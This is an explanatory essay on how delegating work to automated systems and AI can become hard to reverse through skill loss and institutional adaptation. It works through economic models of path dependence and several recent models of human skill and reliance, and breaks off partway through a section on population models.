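# How Delegation to Automated Systems Becomes Hard to Reverse When Skills and Institutions Adapt to It

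## What path dependence means, and how it could apply to delegation

Delegating to an automated system means having it do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. People delegate sums to calculators, level flight to autopilots and the first screening of loan applications to scoring formulas, and in the past few years they have delegated a good deal of writing and programming to generative AI. In principle they could take most of this work back, but doing so could be too difficult or expensive, because people who stop doing a task lose practice at it, and organisations rearrange themselves around the system that does it. Since the 1980s economists have studied a similar problem, which they call path dependence, to understand why some technologies stay in use after the reasons for choosing them have gone.

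Ruth, an invented accountant, closes the monthly books of a mid-sized firm. She matches the bank statements to the ledger, investigates the differences and writes the adjusting entries. Doing this by hand costs the firm £10,000 a month in staff time. The firm then buys software that does it for £8,000 a month, and Ruth's job becomes checking its output.

Two years later, Ruth has not matched an account herself for many months. When the system goes down for a day, she works more slowly than she used to and misses things she once caught. This is the practice effect, in which delegation reduces practice and so lowers unaided skill (how well a person does the task when the system is not available) or slows its growth. Because she is slower, Ruth now gives the system the awkward cases she used to handle herself. This is the reliance effect, in which lower unaided skill makes people delegate more.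 Meanwhile, the firm does not replace a clerk who retires, moves the deadline for the close from the tenth working day to the third, and trains new staff only on the software. Its auditors come to expect the software's log. This is the institutional effect, in which changes like these make it harder to work without the system, regardless of Ruth's own skill.

After five years the vendor raises the price to £11,000 a month. Suppose the staff would need a year to recover their old speed, and closing by hand would cost £13,000 a month during that year and £10,000 a month afterwards. The extra £3,000 a month, £36,000 in all, is the switching cost, which is the one-off cost of moving from one way of working to another. If the firm looks two years ahead, going back to hand work costs £276,000 and keeping the software costs £264,000, so it keeps the software. A neighbouring firm that never bought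 the software is quoted the same price, but its practised staff cost only £10,000 a month, so it goes on closing by hand.

The two firms face the same prices and task, but they act differently because of what each did five years earlier. This is an example of path dependence, in which the long-run outcome depends on early choices or events as well as present costs and benefits. Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* contrasts it with path-independent processes, which end in one predictable outcome whatever happens along the way.

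Ruth's firm also shows hysteresis, which means that undoing the cause does not undo the effect, because reversing the effect takes a larger change than producing it did. The firm would have adopted the software at any price under £10,000, but now it would give it up only if the price rose above £11,500. Between those prices the firm is in lock-in, a state that users would not leave even if an alternative became as good or somewhat better. They would leave for a large enough advantage, so at £12,000 the firm would pay for the year of relearning and give up the software.

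### Arthur's adoption model

Ruth's firm got stuck because of its own history, but a firm can also get stuck because of what other firms do, if a technology becomes more worthwhile the more it is used. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. For instance, software makers learn from their users, and colleges teach the packages that employers use. The usual textbook assumption is the reverse, that a technology becomes less worthwhile as it spreads. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur gives the example of Norway, where good dam sites are limited, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads and ends up sharing the market with oil.

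Arthur modeled a market with increasing returns in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the final version in 1989. Firms arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks one of two technologies and keeps it. Suppose the two technologies are automated and manual closing of accounts. Half the firms, type R, naturally prefer automation, and the other half, type S, prefer manual work. In Puffert's numbers, a firm gets a payoff of 10 from the technology it prefers and 8 from the other before anyone has adopted either. Each adoption then adds 0.1 to that technology's payoff for all later firms.

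An S-type firm therefore compares 8 plus a tenth of the number of automated firms with 10 plus a tenth of the number of manual ones:

| Automated firms so far | Manual firms so far | Automation pays an S-type firm | Manual work pays it | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | manual |
| 30 | 20 | 11 | 12 | manual |
| 45 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | either |
| 50 | 25 | 13 | 12.5 | automation |

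The firm switches to automation once automation leads by more than 20 adoptions. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model, gives the general threshold as (b − a)/s, where b is the firm's payoff from its preferred technology with no other adopters, a is its payoff from the rival with no other adopters, and s is the amount each adoption adds to a technology's payoff. In this example, the threshold is (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20.

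Until a firm switches, the lead is equally likely to rise by one, when an R-type firm arrives, or fall by one, when an S-type does. It eventually passes 20 in one direction or the other, after an average of 441 adoptions (21 × 21) if an indifferent firm follows its own taste. From then on, both types choose the leading technology, and its lead only grows. Every run of the model begins from zero adoptions, so the order of arrivals, not the starting point, determines which technology wins. This illustrates the distinction that Page draws in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* between path dependence and sensitivity to initial conditions.

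The growing lead also explains why Arthur thought that small subsidies fail after lock-in. At a lead of 21, automation is worth 0.1 more than manual work to an S-type firm, so a subsidy of 0.2 would bring such firms back to manual work. A hundred adoptions later the gap is 10.1, and the subsidy would have to be larger than that.

The coin-tossing is probably the part least relevant to delegation, because firms automate their accounts when software is cheaper, not because of a run of luck in who came to market first. Arthur himself said that in the most common real case, a technology suits the conditions of its day, users and machinery adjust to it, and then conditions change. His model can represent this with a run of R-type firms followed by only S-types. If fifty R-types come first, the first S-type would get 13 from automation and 10 from manual work. It automates, and so does every firm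 after it, although none of these S-types would have done so in an empty market.

The model has two limits. First, increasing returns don't always lead one technology to take the whole market. *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence* (Bassanini and Dosi, 1999) showed that even unbounded increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and that the outcome depends on how strong the returns are relative to how much adopters differ. With the numbers above, if the benefit from other adopters stopped growing at 1.5, an S-type firm could never get more than 9.5 from automation and would never switch. Second, each of Arthur's firms chooses only once. Ruth chooses every month, and her earlier choices change what she is able to do, so her case needs models that include skill as a variable.

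### David's three conditions

Arthur's model assumes increasing returns. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the history of the typewriter keyboard to examine where they come from and why people cannot simply switch later. He found three conditions. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of the system had to fit together. For example, a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists had memorised its layout. The second was economies of scale, as the cost of using a layout fell when more people adopted it. The third was that people had made "quasi-irreversible" investments, which were hard to undo.

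A trained skill is an investment of this kind. It takes months to acquire, and its owner cannot sell it or easily convert it into a different skill. David pointed out that by the 1890s a manufacturer could change a machine's keyboard layout at little cost, while retraining a typist was expensive. So the manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists.

Delegation has the same asymmetry, though it may work out differently. A vendor can add a feature to accounting software in a few weeks, but Ruth needs a year to get her old speed back. When a gap opens between what the software does and what the staff can do, it is easier to extend the software, which takes away a little more of their practice. David did not argue this, and the analogy is imperfect because his typists were locked in by a skill they had, while Ruth's firm is locked in because its staff have lost one.

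He also noticed that employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take her new skill to another office. He remarked that the wartime US Navy, which was not an ordinary employer, was the one that tried retraining typists on a rival keyboard. An employer considering paying Ruth to keep up her manual accounting has the same problem.

But one person's lost skill cannot hold a system in place forever. Puffert calls the survival of old equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. By that reasoning, Ruth's lost skill should stop mattering when she retires, since her successor has to learn some method and could as well learn to close the books by hand. The effect can outlast one career because the parts of a system have to fit together. Railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so whatever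 they buy has to work with what they already have. Ruth's successor likewise has to fit the third-day deadline, the reduced staff and the auditors' demand for a log. David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) makes a similar argument about organisations in general. It argues that past experience gives people shared expectations, which let them coordinate without orders from above, and that an organisation's channels and codes for passing information resemble durable capital. If that is right, the practice effect matters most over months and years, and the institutional effect over decades.

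### When persistence is a mistake

None of this implies that Ruth's firm acted foolishly. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis complained that writers on the subject conflated three claims of very different strength. Their three "degrees" of path dependence are still the clearest test of whether persistence is an error.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, because no available path was better. By the time of the price rise, Ruth's firm has saved £2,000 a month for five years, or £120,000. It now pays £1,000 a month more than a practised staff would cost, and at that rate it would take ten years to lose what it saved. If the firm could have kept the skill only by giving up most of the saving, it chose well, even though it is now locked in. Liebowitz and Margolis include in this class a factory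 that keeps an outdated machine because running it costs less than buying and running a new one.

In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice that was not an error, because nobody could have known at the time that it would turn out worse than some alternative. The firm is in this position if nobody could have foreseen the vendor's price rise. The category also includes cases where experience has revealed a better arrangement, but the losses from changing the institutions would exceed the gains.

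Third-degree path dependence is the real mistake, because people pass up a feasible option that they knew, or could have found out, was better. Suppose that two closes a year by hand would have kept Ruth and her colleagues in practice. Each would have cost £2,000 more than using the software, or £20,000 in total over the five years. When the price went up, the firm could have returned to hand work at once and saved £24,000 over the next two years. If the vendor had announced the rise when it sold the software, skipping the practice was a third-degree error, though a fairly small one, with a net loss of £4,000. If the rise was only a possibility, with a chance below five in six, skipping the practice was not an error, because the practice would have cost more than it could be expected to save.

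Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that third-degree cases are common. They criticized a second example of Arthur's, in which technology A returns 10 to its first adopter and 0.1 more with each further adoption, while B returns only 4 at first but gains 0.3 each time. B is the better technology once it has more than thirty adopters. It never gets that many, because the first adopter prefers 10 to 4, and each adoption of A then raises A's return while B's stays at 4. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that this is an avoidable error only if somebody knows that B is better and yet fails to profit from knowing it. An owner of B could sell it below cost until enough people had adopted it, then recover the money.

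That objection is strong where the better technology has an owner. A software company, for example, can pay people to try its product. But nobody owns the ability to close accounts by hand, and David's point about typists explains why no single employer will invest much in it. So if delegation is sometimes the worse path, the correction that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on would be weakest in those cases. Colleges, professional bodies or regulators might provide that correction instead.

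Puffert, replying for the other side, argues that the cases which interested Arthur and David mostly involve imperfect foresight, so remediable error was never their main concern. He adds that the three degrees don't account for winners and losers. Ruth's firm may come out well ahead while Ruth, who is looking for a job at a firm that still works by hand, does not. In a later answer to his critics, David held that judging the economic importance of path dependence requires specifying what would have happened otherwise and comparing whole paths rather than their end states. For example, a study that looked only at year six would miss the £120,000 that Ruth's firm saved before it had anything to regret.

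### The pocket calculator

Many tools last simply because they are better. Few people with a pocket calculator multiply six-digit numbers on paper, and many adults would struggle with long division. Practice and reliance effects may well both be present here. But a calculator is faster and more accurate than a pencil at nearly any level of human skill, so even someone who was excellent at long division would still use one. Different early buyers would very likely have led to the same outcome, so the process is path-independent by Puffert's definition. A trained skill can make lock-in more likely, but engineers gave up the slide rule for the calculator despite years of training on slide rules.

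Lost skill and heavy use are therefore poor evidence of lock-in. A better test is whether people keep using a tool after it loses its advantage. Suppose calculators began to give a wrong answer one time in twenty. If people brushed up their arithmetic and went back to paper, they had been using calculators because they were better. If they put up with the errors because relearning was too much trouble and schools had stopped teaching the method, they had already been locked in, perhaps for decades, with no reason to notice. Ruth's firm was locked in this way for five years. While the software cost £8,000, price alone explained why the firm used it, and the growing switching cost had no visible effect.

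### What would show the whole loop

The practice effect is the easiest part to test. A researcher would compare people who had delegated a task with similar people who had not. Both groups would do the task without the system, because output with the system on isn't evidence for or against the effect.

The reliance effect is harder to test for. Low skill and heavy use could be correlated even without it, because people with little skill delegate more from the start, and because an improvement in the tool both raises delegation and reduces practice. A researcher would have to change skill separately, for example by giving refresher training to a random half of a firm's accountants, and then see whether that half delegated less than the other half while the tool and its price stayed the same.

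Finding both effects would still not show that delegation is hard to reverse, because the loop between them can be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a price cut raises delegation by 10 percentage points, this lowers skill by 4 points on some test, and the lower skill raises delegation by another 2 percentage points. The next round adds 0.4, the one after that adds 0.08, and the total increase settles at 12.5. When the price goes back up, the same effects run in reverse, and delegation and skill return to their original levels. The loop alone can produce two lasting outcomes only if, over some range, each round is at least as large as the one before it. Two lasting outcomes are also possible if going back takes a fixed amount of time or effort, like the year of relearning at Ruth's firm.

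The most important evidence is therefore what people do once the tool loses its original advantage, whether because it gets more expensive or worse or because the alternative catches up. The researcher checks whether delegation falls back to the level of comparable people who never adopted the tool and now face the same prices. This comparison has to cover a longer period than relearning takes. If Ruth's colleagues are back to closing the books by hand after eighteen months, the firm had a slow recovery rather than hysteresis.

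## Models of one person's skill and reliance

A model of Ruth's case needs one rule for how delegation changes skill and another for how skill changes delegation. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) combined two such rules. They proved that the same person, with the same AI, can end up either doing everything herself or delegating everything, depending on where she starts.

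### Two equations

Suppose Ruth's firm takes on a trainee who reconciles many similar accounts every week. The trainee's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 her unaided work is as good as it can be. She delegates a fraction d of the accounts to an AI with skill a and does the rest herself. Her supervisor marks everything. The trainee's own work has an error score of (1 − s)², and the AI's has one of (1 − a)². If s is 0.4 and a is 0.5, the trainee's error score is 0.36 and the AI's is 0.25.

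The trainee learns from the accounts she does herself, and she learns faster the further she is from perfect, because bigger errors teach her more. Practice therefore pushes her skill up by (1 − d)(1 − s). She gets no practice on the accounts she delegates, so she forgets, and the more skill she has, the more she loses. This pushes her skill down by Δds, where Δ is the speed of forgetting relative to learning. Together:

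rate of change of skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δds]

The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 by slowing all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for that purpose and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

Delegation follows results. If the AI's accounts have fewer errors than the trainee's, she delegates more, and if hers are better, she delegates less. The constant κ sets how fast she adjusts:

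rate of change of delegation = κ × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

If the firm fixes the delegated share d, only the skill equation matters. As skill rises, practice adds less and forgetting removes more, so the two balance at exactly one level, (1 − d)/(1 − d + Δd). With Δ = 2, a trainee who must delegate 30% of her accounts ends up with a skill of 0.54, whatever her starting skill. If the firm later cuts the share to 10%, her skill rises to 0.82, the same level she would have reached if she had never delegated 30%. The practice effect alone therefore produces neither path dependence nor hysteresis.

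If the trainee chooses d herself, an equilibrium requires both her skill and her delegation to stop changing. Her delegation stops changing at a level between 0 and 1 only if she is exactly as good as the AI. With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, her skill also stops changing there if she delegates one third of the accounts. But this equilibrium is unstable. If she delegates slightly more, her skill falls below the AI's, so she delegates even more and her skill falls further. If she delegates slightly less, her skill rises above the AI's, so she delegates even less and her skill rises further.

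Mathematicians call such a point a saddle because a process can approach it along one curve but moves away from it in other directions. Here that curve is the tipping point. If the trainee starts on the side with more delegation, she ends up with full delegation and no skill, and if she starts on the other side, she ends up with full skill and no delegation. Each side is the basin of attraction of the outcome it leads to.

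Huang and Vishnoi proved all this for every AI skill strictly between 0 and 1 and for every positive speed of forgetting and adjustment. Most of the proof shows that the boundary is a single unbroken curve and that a trainee cannot alternate forever between practising and delegating. They also proved that the boundary never falls as skill rises, so beginners can delegate the least without crossing it.

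### Two trainees with the same skill

For most of their graphs, Huang and Vishnoi set a = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3. Suppose two trainees, Ana and Ben, both start at skill 0.4 under those conditions. Ana begins by delegating 10% of her accounts. Ben begins at 30%, perhaps because he has heard better things about the software. Stepping the two equations forward in small increments gives these paths (the unit of time is arbitrary, since nobody has fitted the model to real learners):

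| Time | Ana's skill | Ana's delegation | Ben's skill | Ben's delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

At first the AI is better than both Ana and Ben, so both delegate more, but they still practise enough to improve. Ana overtakes the AI at about time 1, when she is delegating about 12% of her work, and from then on she takes work back. Ben's skill peaks at about 0.43, when he is delegating about 40% of his accounts and his remaining practice no longer makes up for what he forgets. A person with a skill of 0.4 ends up like Ana if they delegate less than about 24% of their work, and like Ben if they delegate more.

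If the firm had held Ben at his original 30%, his skill would have reached 0.54, above the AI's 0.5. Without the AI, he would have passed 0.5 by time 0.74. He loses his skill because he keeps adjusting to results, and each adjustment looks sensible because the AI outperforms him at every moment. He compares the AI with his current skill, but the relevant comparison is with the skill he would have developed.

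Delegation therefore helps Ben only briefly. On the first day, delegating 30% of his work cuts his error cost from 0.36 to 0.33. His error cost eventually settles at 0.25, the AI's own level, while that of a trainee without AI would approach zero. Huang and Vishnoi proved that this reversal from benefit to harm eventually happens to everyone who starts out less skilled than the AI. Even Ana stays slightly behind a trainee who never used AI, though the gap closes over time.

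Ben is also locked in, much as Ruth's firm was between its two prices. At the start, he would not have increased his delegation to an AI with a skill of 0.4 or less. At time 10, he would start delegating less only if the AI's skill fell below 0.11. If someone took the AI away, practice alone would bring his own skill back above 0.5 in about 3 units of time and to 0.86 in about 10, but his day-to-day results give him no reason to try to regain it.

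### Why everyone ends at an extreme

Real people rarely delegate all or none of a kind of work. The model ends at these extremes because, under its delegation rule, the trainee keeps delegating more as long as the AI is better by any margin, until the AI does all the work. The size of the AI's advantage affects only how quickly this happens.

Under this rule, the loop between skill and delegation is always strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose instead that Ben has a preferred amount of delegation for each level of skill and stops when he reaches it. Near the balance point, each extra percentage point of delegation eventually lowers skill by about 0.011, so the loop sustains itself only if Ben delegates at least 0.9 percentage points more for each 0.01 of skill he loses. If he responds less than that, the changes shrink from round to round and he settles at an intermediate level of delegation.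 The model is based on the assumption that people respond strongly enough to sustain the loop, but whether they do is an empirical question.

A second assumption is that any trainee who keeps working unaided approaches a perfect skill of 1, so she eventually outperforms any imperfect AI. If human skill levelled off below the AI's, delegation would rise from every starting point and there would be only one outcome, as with the pocket calculator. The model therefore applies to tasks at which a practised person can still outperform the AI.

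The third is that one number describes the trainee's skill, and that the delegated accounts are a random sample of her work. Huang and Vishnoi show that an AI with uneven quality fits into the same equations if it is given an average skill. For example, an AI that is flawless on half the accounts and useless on the other half has a skill of 0.29. But that figure applies to a trainee who cannot tell the two halves apart. A trainee who could would delegate the half that the AI does perfectly, keep doing the other half, and stay good at it. Their version with two skills does not allow for this, because the trainee still has the same delegation rate for all her work.

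They tried eight variants altogether, and both outcomes survived in all of them, though not with the same degree of proof:

| Change to the model | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI quality varies between tasks | Same equations, with an average AI skill | Exact derivation |
| User misjudges the AI | Overestimating it enlarges the full-delegation basin | Analysis |
| Other penalties for error | The basins change size | Analysis and simulation |
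| Noisy feedback | Chance decides the cases near the boundary | Simulation |
| Two skills | The boundary becomes a surface | Simulation |
| User also learns from the AI's output | Skill under full delegation stays above zero | Steady state derived, the rest simulated |
| AI improves over time | The boundary moves as the AI improves | Approximation and simulation |
| AI output depends partly on the user's skill | Skill affects delegation less strongly | Simulation |

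The variant in which people learn from the AI's output is probably the closest to present-day generative AI, since people usually read what it writes. If such learning is half as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything keeps a skill of 0.17 in the example with a = 0.5. Stronger learning raises this level towards the AI's skill but never above it. It also lowers the skill of people who are better than the AI, because in this variant they pick up its habits.

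Huang and Vishnoi call their model qualitative. They explain how to estimate its parameters from records of delegated tasks combined with randomly timed tests without AI, but they applied this method only to invented data. The experiments they cite, in which people helped by AI did worse once it was gone, support the first equation much more than the second.

### Better AI catches more people and costs them less

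Huang and Vishnoi proved that a more skilled AI enlarges the full-delegation basin. A better AI outperforms more people, so more of them start by handing work over, and each must gain more skill before she has a reason to stop. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the balance point moves to skill 0.7 and 18% delegation. At skill 0.4, the boundary of the basin falls from 24% delegation to about 5%, so Ana, who started at 10%, now ends up delegating everything, as Ben does. For anyone who starts with some delegation and less than perfect skill, some imperfect AI is skilled enough to lead to full delegation.

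However, full delegation to a better AI produces better work. The final error cost is 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5, 0.09 if it is 0.7, and 0.01 if it is 0.9. As the AI's skill rises, the basin grows but the damage to output shrinks. The user is no less exposed if the AI fails or becomes unavailable, since she has no skill left in any of these cases.

A mistaken belief that the AI has improved is worse than a real improvement. If Ana wrongly believes that an AI with skill 0.5 has skill 0.7, she follows the same path to full delegation as she would if the belief were true. But once she delegates fully, her error penalty is 0.25 rather than 0.09.

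The risk also depends on how quickly people adjust their reliance on the AI. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI is at greater risk if she adjusts quickly, because she gives up practice before it can improve her skill. Someone more skilled than the AI is safer if she adjusts quickly, because she takes work back sooner.

### What would save Ben

Huang and Vishnoi considered three remedies, but only in theory. The first is for users to react more strongly when they see the AI do worse than they do. In a simulation with reactions twice as strong, the full-skill basin grew. But this helps only people who are already better than the AI. Ben never is, so he never sees the AI do worse than he does, and his path does not change.

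Their second remedy is to add a cost to each use of the AI, whether through self-discipline, an extra step in the software or a training scheme that rewards practice. This makes the AI less attractive but doesn't reduce its ability. For Ben, adding 0.11 to the AI's error cost would be enough, because its total cost would then be 0.36, the same as his own at the start. He would have no reason to delegate more, and his skill would be rising anyway, so he would soon start taking work back.

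The third remedy is to penalise AI work when a supervisor detects it. Huang and Vishnoi suppose that detected work has an error cost of 1 − a instead of (1 − a)². With an AI skill of 0.5, detecting 44% of the delegated work would have the same effect as the extra cost of 0.11. This remedy suits a school better than Ruth's firm, which bought the software to use it.

### A decision-maker who sees the loss coming

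Ben never thinks about his future skill, but the same problem can arise for someone who does. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who knows exactly how much skill she will lose by using AI and weighs that loss against the gain. In the model, she may still use the AI and end up less productive than before.

A worker with skill s who delegates a fraction d of her work produces:

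output = (1 − d)s + (α + βs − γd)d

The first part is her own work. In the second, α is what the AI adds whoever uses it, and β, the complementarity, is how much more it adds in skilled hands. The constant γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful than the last, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards a target that falls as delegation rises:

rate of change of skill = learning rate × (full skill × (1 − d) − s)

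A worker who delegates half her work therefore ends up with half her potential.

Suppose β, γ, full skill and α are all 1, the learning rate is 0.3 a year, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 0.1 a year. Without AI, the worker produces 1 a year. Since β is 1, the AI adds d − d², net of the work it replaces, at any level of skill.

The decision-maker chooses d by weighing this year's output against future skill. A little more delegation adds 1 − 2d to this year's output but reduces skill at a rate of 0.3 a year. An extra unit of skill produces 1 a year at first. This advantage fades at 0.3 a year and the decision-maker discounts it at 0.1, so its present value is 1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 2.5. The skill lost is therefore worth 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. She increases delegation until 1 − 2d equals 0.75, which gives d = 0.125.

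On the day the decision-maker adopts the AI, the worker's output jumps from 1 to 1.11. Skill then declines from 1 towards 0.875, and output falls with it, returning to 1 after about seven years and settling at 0.98. The decision-maker knows this from the start and accepts it because the early gains are worth more to her than the later losses. Adopting the AI raises the discounted value of the worker's output from 10 to 10.16.

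Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss and prove when it occurs. With these numbers, the decision-maker ignores an AI whose gain, α, is below 0.75. If α is between 0.75 and 1.25, she adopts it and output ends up lower than before. If α is above 1.25 but below the point where she would delegate everything, output ends up higher. Less patient decision-makers accept a lasting loss over a wider range of α.

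In this example, output can stay below its old level indefinitely without any path dependence. When β is 1, the best amount of delegation is the same at every level of skill, so losing skill gives no reason to delegate more, and a worker who starts at half skill ends at 0.875, the same as one who starts at full skill. If the AI's gain fell to 0.75, the decision-maker would stop using it at once, and half of the lost skill would return within 2.3 years.

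### When the loss falls on somebody else

In this model, a worker who decides for herself how much to delegate cannot make herself worse off, because she could always have refused the AI. She can end up worse off if someone else decides. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the worker's lifetime payoff, by her own reckoning, is lower than without AI.

An impatient manager can cause this. Caosun and Aral assign a discount rate of 0.33 to a manager who expects to stay for three years. In the example above, he would set delegation at 0.26 instead of 0.125. Output jumps to 1.19 and falls below its old level only after about four and a half years, when he has already left. It eventually settles at 0.93. A worker who discounts at 0.1 is worse off than without AI under this manager, or any other who discounts at more than 0.3.

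But her lifetime payoff falls by only about 0.3%, because she also benefited from the good years. That figure is calculated as if she receives everything she produces. Her loss is larger if the firm keeps most of the early gain and she takes her reduced skill to her next job.

Skill may also be worth something outside the job, for example by helping the worker find another one. A firm that ignores this value delegates too much even if it is as patient as the worker. In the same example, the worker loses once a unit of skill is worth more to her outside the job than a sixth of what it produces inside it. This condition seems easier to meet than extreme impatience. An accountant in a city with many employers might well value her skill that highly, though she might not if she never expects to change jobs.

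Caosun and Aral derive their remedies from the same calculation. Firms could judge managers by how their staff's skills develop over several years, or schedule regular work without AI. They could also redesign work to depend more on judgment, for instance by having junior lawyers write their own analysis before seeing the AI's. Each remedy means losing some output now, which an impatient manager is unwilling to accept. Warning him about skill loss would not help, because in the model he already knows about it.

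### Novices and experts

Whether lost skill leads to more delegation depends on β, which is how much a user's own skill improves the results they get with the AI. β is high for planning a client's strategy, because an experienced user knows what to ask and which answers to reject. It is low for drafting reports from a template, because the AI does nearly as well for a beginner.

Caosun and Aral proved that if β is above 1, skilled workers delegate more than unskilled ones. The loop then corrects itself, because an expert who delegates heavily loses skill, finds the AI less useful, delegates less and recovers. Everyone with the same potential ends up at the same skill level. Huang and Vishnoi's equations rule out this reversal of the reliance effect. Even in their variant where the AI's output depends on the user, the result is an average of the user's and the AI's skills, so an expert never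 gains by working with a weaker AI.

If β is below 1, low-skilled workers gain most from the AI, so they delegate most and lose most practice. Up to a point, this only slows their learning. Caosun and Aral argue that if the effect is strong enough, novices lose all their skill while experts reach their full potential. In their example, with β = 0.3, α = 2.5, full skill of 5, and learning and discount rates of 0.1, a skill level of 1.67 separates the two groups.

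That dividing line, however, applies to a decision-maker who ignores the future and maximises only today's output. Such a person would set d at 1.25 − 0.35s. A worker with skill 1 would then delegate 90% of her work. Her skill would fall towards 0.5, and she would delegate more as it fell. A worker with skill 2 would delegate 55%. Her skill would rise towards 2.25, and she would delegate less as it rose. Between them, at 1.67, skill would stay constant.

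The result changes if the decision-maker looks ahead. A complete novice who delegates everything produces 1.5 a year permanently, which is worth 15 at a discount rate of 0.1. If she avoids the AI and practises, her output climbs towards 5 and is worth 25 in total, so a decision-maker with foresight would not let her skill fall to zero at this rate. (Caosun and Aral's formula for the foresighted policy has no real solution at these values, because it requires the square root of a negative number.) At a discount rate of 0.25 the order reverses, and full delegation is worth 6 against about 5.7 for practice. The example therefore shows how novices and experts could diverge permanently in skill, but only if the decision-maker is short-sighted.

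Impatience matters more than Caosun and Aral's presentation suggests, because in the illustrated case it creates the dividing line. They say that where the line exists, a less patient decision-maker moves it upwards, so a worker who would have become an expert under her own choices ends up with no skill under her manager's.

There is some evidence that β captures a real difference between jobs. Caosun and Aral compared seven earlier experiments on AI and productivity, using official ratings of how much judgment each occupation requires. The ratings separated the three experiments in which AI mainly helped weaker workers from the two in which it mainly helped stronger ones. The comparison covers who gains at first, and Caosun and Aral say it does not test whether anyone's skill later declines.

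They also point out that β may change over time. Workers who check every suggestion in the first month may accept most of them by the sixth, and their judgment then adds less to the result even though the software is unchanged. The model also leaves out gains in skill, whether from AI that teaches or from new abilities people develop while using AI. A programmer who forgets some syntax but gets better at designing systems appears in these equations only as someone who has lost skill.

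### If lost skill is harder to rebuild

Ben and Caosun and Aral's worker both recover if they stop delegating and practise. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, dropped that assumption. His subject is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which he calls adaptive capacity, and it may belong to a worker, a firm or a research team. People maintain it by exploring: they diagnose problems themselves, test alternatives and revise. AI that supplies finished answers reduces exploration, and capacity, z, changes as follows:

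rate of change of capacity = η × e × z^γ × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − e) × z

Here e is the amount of exploration, η the speed of rebuilding and ρ the speed of decay. Most importantly, γ, which in this model measures how far rebuilding depends on existing capacity, is greater than 1. With γ = 2, halving a team's capacity when it is already low cuts the rebuilding term to about a quarter but only halves the loss from decay. Below some level, capacity therefore decays faster than it is rebuilt.

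Battu proved that high capacity cannot be sustained if exploration falls below a critical amount. In his example, exploration is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 with full use of it, and it reaches the critical amount when AI use is 58% of the maximum. Capacity can remain high if AI use stays below that level, but above it capacity is lost whatever its starting level.

He also proved that giving up the AI may not restore lost capacity. Without AI, the team in his example settles at a capacity of 0.95. But if a period of heavy use has pushed capacity below about 0.05, it keeps falling even after the team stops using AI. The team then has to rebuild some capacity directly, for instance through apprenticeships or protected practice, before ordinary work can maintain it again. This hysteresis is stronger than Ben's, because even giving up the tool completely doesn't undo its effect.

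With these numbers, the team would reach the point of no return only after losing about 95% of its capacity, which would take about five units of time at full AI use. The danger is greater if the team cuts back to half the maximum AI use instead of stopping, because the point of no return then rises from 0.05 to 0.29. Battu offers these figures only as illustrations, and none of them comes from data.

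The loss may also go unnoticed until it matters. As capacity falls in Battu's model, familiar work can continue smoothly, but the chance of escaping an outdated routine drops steeply. If a routine is moderately hard to leave, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.3 makes escape about ten times less likely. Ruth's firm would see nothing wrong in its monthly accounts until a change in tax law made the old procedure useless.

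In the main version of the model, Battu sets AI use independently of capacity, so lower capacity does not make anyone delegate more. The hysteresis comes entirely from the assumption that rebuilding gets harder as capacity falls. He notes that capacity recovers smoothly if γ is below 1. He chooses a value above 1 because, he argues, rebuilding needs mentors, established routines and institutional memory. Most of these belong to organisations, and the assumption is more doubtful for a single person, because people often relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. Ruth could probably get her speed back with a year of practice, but her firm might find it harder to rebuild if everyone who could teach the next trainee had retired.

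## Models of populations and shared knowledge

Ben, the trainee in Huang and Vishnoi's equations, chooses how much to delegate based only on his own results. Most people who delegate work have colleagues, who compete for the same clients, copy each other's methods and build on each other's findings. One person's delegation can therefore change the value of delegation for everyone else. In three models from 2026, this effect operates through pay, the data that AI learns from, and the knowledge that a profession shares.

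### Copying better-paid colleagues

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, modelled a large population whose members each do a task either by hand or with AI. Suppose they are the freelance copywriters of one city. A copywriter who works by hand earns an amount equal to her skill, which can rise to 1. One who uses AI earns:

pay with AI = b − cx

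Here b is the value of AI to its first user, and x is the fraction of copywriters who use it. The constant c measures crowding, the loss of value as AI-written copy becomes common and clients keep seeing the same ideas. An AI user's skill does not affect her pay.

A copywriter's skill rises towards 1 while she works by hand and falls towards a floor, r, while she uses AI. Occasionally she compares her pay with that of a colleague picked at random, and the more the colleague earns, the more likely she is to copy the colleague's method. A few copywriters also switch methods at random.

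In Frigerio and colleagues' main example, c is 0.25 and r is zero. If b is 0.6, and skills have had time to adjust, pay depends on the number of AI users as follows:

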